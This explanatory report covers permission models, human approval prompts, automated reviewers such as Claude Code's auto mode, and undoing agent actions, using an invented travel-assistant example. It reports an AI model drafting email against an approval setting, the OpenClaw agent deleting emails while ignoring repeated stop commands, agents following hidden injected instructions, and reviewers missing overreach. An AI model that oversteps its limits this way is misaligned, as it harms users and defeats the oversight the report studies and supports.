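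Review takes one block of attention, close to four minutes per answer in the last Magentic-UI study, and the user can choose when to do it. Involvement takes less time at each stop, but the user has to stay nearby throughout. Sabouri and colleagues did not report completion times, so how long PISTA takes is unknown. Eight of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the assistant running and come back later, which is much of the appeal of delegating.

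Pu and colleagues measured this trade-off in an experiment with Sidecar, the second assistant that lists an agent's unstated decisions. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. Six of the 16 discovered a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. The median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

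People can also supervise an agent without paying attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate visitors, participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of an agent, Operator, doing eight more. They could object by pausing the video or skipping ahead. Letting it play counted as approval, so an approval could mean that a participant agreed with the action or had looked away.

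Mittal and colleagues recommend a middle course. They would group an agent's steps under the user's goals and consult the user when the terms of the task change, instead of asking for approval of every action. In the example, the traveller asked to move the flight and the hotel but not to cancel a dinner, so the software would check before cancelling it. "Do you still want to go on Wednesday?" would take a few seconds to answer. But the software would have to detect that the cancellation changed the task, and the assistant in the example treated it as part of the task.

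## Permission models: how limits are stated and enforced

The log entry for the cancelled dinner contains a standing rule, "changes to bookings: allow". The user who set it probably meant new dates. The host program also applied it to cancellations, so the assistant cancelled the table without an approval prompt.

A permission is both a limit on what the assistant can do and a statement of that limit to the user. If the actual limit is looser than the stated one, the assistant can do things the user believes they have ruled out. If it is stricter, the assistant keeps stopping at steps the user thought they had approved.

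### From a user's wish to a blocked call

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set limits on an agent. If a vendor instead applied one policy to everybody, such as sending passport details only to recognised airlines, it would not suit customers who book through a small travel agency or those who never want to share their passport details.

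They follow each system through three stages. Specification is how the user states a policy, derivation is how the system turns that statement into an internal rule, and enforcement is how it detects a violation. They rank the options within each stage from least to most user control. The ranking for specification is below, with invented examples from the trip.

| What the user provides | In the trip example | A system of this kind |
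|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the request to move the trip | DRIFT |
| A sentence in ordinary language | "Don't cancel anything with friends" | FORGE |
| Security labels | Marks the request as private | PRUDENTIA |
| A choice from a fixed list | Sets cancellations to "always", "once" or "never" | IsolateGPT |
| Rules in a set form | Blocks cancellations of evening bookings | Progent |
| A program | Writes code that checks the calendar before any cancellation | AgentSpec |

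The middle of this ranking is debatable. A user can express far more in a sentence than with three buttons, but can't be sure how the system will interpret the sentence.

A system interprets the user's statement when it derives a limit from it, and the limit can differ from the statement without anyone noticing. AirGapAgent skips this stage because it keeps no internal rule. DRIFT uses a model to predict the rules from the request and its context. ShieldAgent uses a model to translate what the user wrote, so "anything with friends" might become a rule about bookings for more than one person. MiniScope translates with ordinary software, so the same input always gives the same rule. Progent enforces exactly the rule the user set.

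Enforcement has the widest range of options.

| How the system detects a violation | A system of this kind |
|---|---|
| It doesn't, and relies on the agent to comply | VeriSafe Agent |
| The outside tool supplies the check | AC4A |
| A model judges whether the action complies | AirGapAgent |
| A model writes new checking code for each request | GuardAgent |
| A model writes the checking code once, from the policy | AgentSpec |
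| Ordinary software checks the action | Progent |
| The user decides as each case comes up | GAAP |

With Progent, a traveller could read the rule about evening bookings and know that ordinary software would apply it to every call. With DRIFT, models would predict the rules and judge compliance, and the traveller would have no statement of their own to compare with the result.

### What the 21 proposals achieve

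Michael and Roesner identify three aims that recur in these designs. Twelve systems try to keep the user's effort low. Eleven ground their rules in formal methods, such as information flow control, which can stop data labelled private from reaching a tool labelled public. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, so that enforcement does not depend on a model's judgement. This last group includes systems that ask the user, which is somewhat generous because people can answer the same prompt differently on different days.

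The paper concludes that no proposal fully achieves all three aims. However, it lists FORGE among the systems with natural-language rules, those with formal rules and those with deterministic enforcement, and doesn't explain where FORGE falls short. One system may therefore achieve all three aims, but the combination is rare.

A more basic weakness is that only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's decisions but offer no way to prevent or reverse this learning.

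### Five products, and what has changed since the walkthroughs

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial assistants: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's Codex. The products tended towards one of two extremes, constant prompts or automated review that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission and offered no way to approve one in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. Codex had a visible switch for its automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The switch was off by default, but turning it on affected every tool in the session.

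The Claude chatbot provided the clearest case of a limit that didn't match its label. Michael and Roesner set the tool for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's console showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July. A draft does little harm, but an ordinary user would never have opened the console to learn that the setting was not firmly enforced.

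Anthropic has since reorganised these controls. It began merging chat and Cowork on 16 September, according to its *Release notes* (2026). By late November, its *Get started with Claude Cowork* described three modes, which combine with a separate setting for each tool.

| Setting on the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without an automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
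| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The "Needs approval" label reliably leads to a request for approval in only one of the three modes. Auto mode is becoming the default on most plans for individuals and small teams. Anthropic now documents this openly, which is an improvement on a marker in a console, but the label still sounds stricter than the limit it describes.

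The newer "Always ask" setting comes closer to what people might expect, although it was still reaching users gradually. Claude may still be able to get the same information through another tool without asking, and choosing "Always allow" for that tool, even on a phone, overrides the setting. Anthropic writes that Claude "is built to ask", which doesn't make clear whether ordinary software or the model enforces the setting.

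Workplace settings can be stricter than an employee's saved preferences. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, an organisation-wide setting, off by default, controls whether employees can skip approval for tools that change things. While it is off, Cowork ignores any "Always allow" preference an employee has saved for such a tool. Tools that only read are exempt if the connector labels them as read-only, but most custom connectors don't label their tools, so Cowork asks for approval to use any of them.

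### Why account scopes reveal little about consequences

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the access its task requires. For the trip, that would mean access to only three emails, a calendar, a flight and a hotel. The OAuth scopes that users approve rarely divide access that way. "Read and write mail" covers the hotel confirmation along with every other message in the mailbox, and "write" can include filing a message or deleting it.

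A single administrator consent can cover actions with very different consequences. Until July 2026, the Microsoft 365 connector for Claude could only search and read. Its new tools can draft, send and organise email, manage calendar events and update files. Before anyone can use them, Anthropic requires a Microsoft administrator to consent to an updated set of permissions, which covers both drafting messages and sending them.

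Choosing scopes more cleverly helps only up to a point. MiniScope uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. A simple version of that problem is to

minimise Σ wₛxₛ, such that for every tool t the task needs, Σ xₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes that permit t.

Here xₛ is 1 if the user grants scope s and 0 if not, and wₛ measures how much access the scope gives. If "manage bookings" is the only scope that lets the assistant change a hotel date, the smallest workable set has to include it, which also lets the assistant cancel bookings.

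Scopes also apply to the account as a whole rather than to a particular task. Anthropic explains in its guide to connectors that Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service. An assistant therefore can't open a colleague's private files, but it may be able to do anything the user could do with their own bookings.

Surapani and colleagues connect this to an old security problem, the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its authority to carry out a request from someone not entitled to make it. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email still presents a valid access token, but the token doesn't prove that the user delegated this particular action. They argue that software should decide whether to allow each tool call as it happens, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start.

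Rules about named programs can be as uninformative as scopes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line coding agent had written a rule allowing certain commands. Many had allowed Python, which in effect allows everything, since a Python program can run any other command. xAI's *Permissions* therefore separates permissions, which decide whether a call may run, from a sandbox, which limits what an approved call can do to files and the network.

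### Rules by consequence

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system in which users set one rule (allow, ask or never) for each consequence they can recognise, such as spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, or reading private information. Users set rules for each consequence rather than for each tool because a traveller, for example, doesn't care which tool the assistant uses to spend their money.

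Such rules could also cover tools that didn't exist when the user wrote them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, far too many for anyone to consider one by one. Anthropic's developer platform instead asks about every newly added MCP tool unless the developer chooses otherwise.

Yan's software is a proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and an MCP server:

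1. When the server lists its tools, a language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs.
2. The model labels what the tool does, what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The proxy stores these labels.
3. When the assistant calls a tool, the proxy looks up the labels and finds the user's matching rules. If several match, the strictest one applies.
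4. The proxy forwards the call, asks the user or blocks it. It also asks if no rule matches or the model had low confidence in its labels.

To test the model's labelling, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and had three people independently label 120 of them, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model chose the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of those 100 tools and agreed on the main action for 90.0%.

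| Method | Exact set of actions | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scope (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The scores for scopes support the case against using scopes. A scope usually includes the tool's main action, but it also includes other actions, which the main-action score doesn't penalise.

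The effect of labelling errors depends on the rule. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Asking the user about low-confidence labels cut the share missed to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Asking can't help much more, because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold and most of the wrong labels were above it.

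When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five also received different action labels from one run to the next. Because the proxy stores its labels, a wrong label from the first run could persist. These tools were harder than average, so the error rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, but Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the labelling is too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

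Suppose the traveller replaces "changes to bookings: allow" with four rules: ask before spending, ask before sending, never delete, and allow reading private information. The labels below are invented but use Yan's categories.

| Call | Labels | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: reads emails | Read; personal communication | Runs them |
| 6: changes the flight | Modify; spend | Asks |
| 10: cancels the dinner | Delete | Blocks it |
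| 10, with a different label | Modify | Asks, because no rule matches |
| 11: messages a colleague | Send | Asks |

The "never delete" rule protects the dinner reservation only if the model treats a cancellation as a deletion. A cancellation could just as reasonably count as a modification, and then the outcome depends on what the software does when no rule applies. Yan's proxy asks the user, while the simpler interface in Yan's user experiment ran uncovered actions automatically and would have cancelled the reservation. Another limit is that the proxy asks about the flight change even if the new flight costs nothing extra, because the model labels the tool from its description, without access to the details of the individual call.

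Some products already use rules of this kind, though the vendor writes them. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an assistant that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* combines permissions for each website with fixed lists of restricted actions. Claude must ask before entering sensitive information on any site, and it may never make purchases or delete things permanently. But the guide also describes a mode in which Claude "doesn't pause to ask", and elsewhere lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, so even a careful reader can't tell which statement describes the real limit.

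### Predicting what the user would allow

Most of the rules people wrote in Yan's experiment were "ask", which postpones the decision until the assistant acts. Software could instead try to predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an imagined assistant could share specific data with specific tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They trained a system to predict each person's choices from that person's earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences.

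The system was right 85.1% of the time overall. It was highly confident about only 25.9% of requests, and it was right on 94.4% of those. If it decided only those requests, then out of every 100 it would get one or two wrong and leave about 74 to the user.

The system's accuracy fell to 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions. Approving every request would have scored slightly higher, at 69.3%, because people allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. The comparison is a little unfair, since the system refused about 69% of the requests that people wanted to refuse, and approving everything would have refused none. Still, the result is weak evidence that software can guess what a new user wants. A history of one to four queries raised accuracy to 77.7%.

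The test also left out the hardest decisions. Wu and colleagues scored the system only on cases where people chose "always share" or "never share", but people chose "just this once" or "not this time" in more than half of cases. For payment details, which a travel assistant most obviously needs, the system was right only 59.1% of the time and refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Overall, even with a full history, it granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse.

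Past choices are also an imperfect guide to what someone should allow. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from those choices will learn to share too much, and each such decision will count as a correct prediction.

Predicting what users would allow reduces the number of questions an assistant has to ask, but it leaves users without a stated rule to check in advance. The traveller can read "never delete" before the trip and object to it. In contrast, a model predicts that they would give the hotel their passport number based partly on their age, education, gender and stated trust in AI, along with other people's choices. Wu and colleagues want users to be able to revoke such decisions and give feedback, but the traveller can do that only after finding out that the assistant has shared the number.

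## How people decide on permission requests, and automated review in their place

An "ask" rule protects users only if they refuse the right requests. If the assistant had asked "Cancel Wednesday's table for two?", the traveller would have had a good chance to save the dinner. But the question would have appeared among prompts about the flight, the hotel, two meetings and a message, all of which the traveller should have approved.

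### Yan's simulated day

In August 2026, Yan tested how people without software backgrounds handle such requests. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading bank transactions and private messages.

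Each participant used one of three designs. The first group decided on every action. The second group had an automated reviewer that let some actions run and asked the participant about the rest. The third group began by setting a standing rule for each of four consequences: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. All the prompts described the action in plain language, including the amount, data or recipient.

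| | Approval of every action | Automated review plus prompts | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action, and this difference remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They also blocked less than the automated reviewer group, but that difference did not remain significant after the correction.

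The rules offered little protection because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which led to prompts about 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133 of these. "Allow" rules let another 15 run, while "never" rules stopped 31. Even for private information, where every scripted action was overreach, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

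This group approved two thirds of its overreach prompts, while people who saw every action approved 40%, and that difference is harder to explain. "Never" rules raised the group's approval rate by removing some actions that people would probably have refused. But 60% of all the overreach actions in this group went ahead, with or without a prompt, so that can't be the whole explanation. Tiredness is also an unlikely cause, since this group saw fewer prompts than the people who saw every action. Perhaps people who have just chosen "ask" treat the prompt as the protection, but the experiment can't confirm that.

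The prompts also changed people's minds or wore down their objections. Before the task, participants had said what the assistant should do in similar situations. When prompted, they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had said it should never take.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport, and many may have found it helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rates for overreach prompts are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. The simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample, which had only 16 people in that group, gave a similar result.

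Participants felt in control with all three designs, and no rating differed reliably between the standing-rules group and the others. A company that judged its permission settings by how much control users felt would have missed the difference in protection.

The automated reviewer in the second design flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three that the task required. Participants approved 46% of the flagged overreach. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also the user's $35 ride to the airport and two harmless deletions. The design's weak point was how people responded to the warnings, at least on a script with only 18 actions.

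### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of requests to take a single action.

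A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 98% of all requests. The comparison with plans is more suggestive, because it shows that people do object to some things in the same product. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a command that runs tests gives them little to disagree with.

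Developers' own accounts make fatigue more plausible. *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey in which 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of a faster tool.

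Most of these developers still checked requests more carefully when they looked risky: 76.6% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests. Such a user might have noticed the cancelled dinner, but might have missed a message to a colleague among a dozen routine changes.

The study warns software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may approve requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. Systems that predict a user's answers from past ones would learn from those approvals too.

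Some users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run a program called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

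### The planted command

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which the company calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals allow a fuller comparison:

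| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the reviewer. They caught six of the 116 commands that it missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Showing them fewer prompts might have kept the block rate at 17%, which would still be poor protection. The rest of the failure must have other causes, perhaps that testers couldn't interpret some commands or that the outcome mattered little to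 them.

### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records its general release on 10 July. Other developers have built similar reviewers. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives the same reason for the reviewer in the coding tool Cursor, which is that people stop reading repeated prompts.

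In Claude Code, an action goes through roughly these steps:

1. The host program applies the user's own rules. It sets aside rules that would allow almost any command, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Most actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder, run without review.
3. The reviewer checks everything else with a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking.
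4. If that check flags the action, the reviewer examines it again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
5. If the reviewer still objects, the assistant receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the host program goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's comments or the results that tools return. Anthropic withholds the comments so that the assistant can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds the results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. The reviewer therefore can't check where a detail came from, such as whether the assistant looked up or invented a job the user never mentioned.

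A reviewer built this way would receive "Move my trip one day later" and a call to cancel reservation R-2291, but not the new arrival time, so it couldn't determine that the traveller could still make dinner. It might still block the call, because its instructions treat anything the assistant chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Or it might allow the call, on the interpretation that moving a trip includes clearing the evening.

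When Anthropic examined the reviewer's misses, mistakes of that second kind were the most common. The reviewer usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the assistant overwrite the project's history.

In Anthropic's tests from March, the first check alone missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut the unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company has since strengthened the reviewer. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's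 miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The published test figures cover only Claude Code. Many of the reviewer's documented rules concern programming mistakes, such as deleting cloud storage or releasing untested software. There is no comparable measurement for everyday mistakes, such as wrongly cancelling a dinner or sending an email.

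### Does this justify replacing the prompts?

Anthropic ran the main study of its own product and gains commercially if people let its agent work longer without interruption. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts on his blog that automated review is better than constant confirmation requests. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it, and he wants more independent evidence about attacks through hidden instructions.

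An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested such attacks for Anthropic, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effect, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode or other additional safeguards. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what a reviewer can add. The same attacks succeeded against it 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

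The 13.6% figure is also a poor estimate of how well people protect their own affairs. The testers weren't working on their own projects, had no reason to expect a trap, and saw a shell command (a line of text that tells a computer what to do), which can be hard to read. People in Yan's experiment read plain descriptions and refused about 60% of overreach when they had to approve every action. The tasks were very different, but the gap is a reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to a prompt such as "Cancel your table for two on Wednesday at 19:30".

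Data from real sessions partly address this objection, because the users were doing their own work. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a company's live database. The model flagged such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, so these percentages don't apply to sessions in general. The rates could also differ even if the two modes were equally safe. In an invented example, each mode has 1,000 sessions, five of them harmful. If the safety system flagged 79 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Nothing suggests that this happened,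 but the comparison can't rule it out.

Users also chose their own mode at that time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. Many people who approve actions manually have rules that allow some commands without a prompt, so a harmful action in a "manual" session may have run without a human reviewing it.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that automated review works better than a person approving shell commands out of habit, but it does not establish that automated review works better than a person who is asked a few clear questions about their own bookings. Anthropic made a similar distinction in March, writing that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully and is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

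### Better prompts instead

If people approve dangerous requests because the prompts tell them too little, a company could improve the prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that are dangerous because of earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note, copying the raw invoices into a file and then asking to send that file to the auditor. The prompt looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

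Eighty volunteers each judged 12 permission requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The simplest was an ordinary prompt. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth rearranged the same facts and stated their combined consequence, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to an auditor.

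| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The summary didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

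Better prompts can clearly help, but they take time. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take a user 55 minutes. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably not keep reading the summaries so closely.

Informative prompts therefore seem best suited to a small number of decisions, with software handling the rest. Software can also use the information that Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers. Their monitor tracks which sources an agent used to build each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

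*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to ask fewer questions, in which systems replace step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people engage with plans. But an early plan for the trip might not have mentioned the dinner, so such a system would still need to ask before cancelling anything.

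### What experienced users do

Users of coding agents already move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar progression, users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

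Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in. It argues that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The interruptions make it unlikely that these users had stopped paying attention. However, experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who dislike the product probably leave before their 750th session. The interruption rate measures involvement in the work more than safety checks, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

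Anthropic also acknowledges that this style of supervision suits software unusually well. With email, by contrast, a user watching the assistant can interrupt only after the recipient has the message.

### What the user needs to see of the reviewer

When an automated reviewer decides on permission requests, the user may want to inspect its decisions too. In the practitioner survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record such as an audit log, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources.

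According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code blocks an action, it normally notifies the user and lists the action under a "Recently blocked" tab, where the user can approve it so that Claude may try again. In most sessions, the refusal sent to Claude names the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but includes no written explanation. Users can also print the full list of default rules. Some blocks don't appear in the tab, for example when the automated reviewer's response is unreadable and the host program stops the action as a precaution.

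A user also needs to see what the assistant did after a refusal. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. An automated reviewer's refusals can raise the same doubt, since the assistant is instructed to look for a safer path. Listing each refused action beside what the assistant tried next would let the user judge whether it had found an acceptable alternative or repeated the same action in another form.

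A limit that a user states only in conversation can be lost. If a user writes "don't cancel anything", the automated reviewer treats it as a reason to block cancellations, but it rereads the conversation each time instead of storing a rule. The limit may therefore disappear when the host program shortens a long conversation. A display of the limits currently in force would show users when a limit had been lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a formal rule that denies the action.

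The reviewer's most serious errors are among the actions it allowed, so a list of blocked actions won't include them. The log should therefore record whether each allowed action ran because of the user's own rule, a built-in exception or the reviewer's judgement. If the entry for the dinner cancellation read "allowed by the reviewer", the traveller would know that nobody had agreed to it in advance.

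The most useful addition would be the user's words that the reviewer took as permission, because the reviewer's mistakes are usually about what the user consented to. A traveller who read "Cancelled dinner, on the basis of: 'Move my trip one day later'" could spot the faulty inference immediately. The present design often couldn't provide this explanation, because most actions pass the first check, which produces only a yes or a no without reasons.

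## Stopping an assistant and undoing what it did

A traveller who spots the faulty inference still has to get their dinner reservation back. While the assistant is working, they can redirect it with new information ("I still want to go to dinner") or stop it. Both affect only the tool calls it hasn't made yet. Once a call has run, the user may be able to reverse the change completely by restoring the earlier state. Otherwise they have to compensate with another action that repairs some of the effects.

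| Call | What the user can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5: reads emails and the calendar, searches for flights | Nothing to undo | The assistant has read the messages |
| 8–9: moves two meetings | Restore: move them back | Other guests have seen the new times |
| 12: saves the note about the user's back | Restore: delete the note | Anything a later session did with it |
| 6: changes the flight | Compensate: change it back, if there is a seat | A fee or a higher fare |
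| 7: changes the hotel dates | Compensate: change them back, if there is a room | A higher rate |
| 10: cancels the dinner | Compensate: book again, if the table is free | No table |
| 11: messages a colleague | Compensate: send a correction | The colleague has read the first message |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever undoes the action can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The flight fails the second condition because the airline has to agree, and the message fails the third. The meetings pass only on a lenient reading that ignores the notifications a calendar sends to other guests. Waghmare and Sufi take that reading but accept that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

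They also sorted 536 MCP tools by how far a user could undo their effects. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts written with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools first labelled restorable, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only two tools in the sample were finally rated restorable. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but a true undo seems to be rare.

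### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat. It had handled a small test inbox well for weeks, so she asked it to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

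Willison (2026) reproduces posts by Meta's safety director and describes her screenshot of a chat with her AI assistant, OpenClaw. At 6:00 pm she asked the assistant what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

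According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the host program had to shorten the conversation, which removed her instruction. That is plausible, but she wasn't certain of the whole cause. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the assistant's files, but thought she might have missed one.

Either way, her limit existed only as text for the model to read. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. In its apology, the assistant told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. This rule had the same weakness, because it was another instruction to the same model and the host program did not enforce it.

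### Requests to stop and enforced stops

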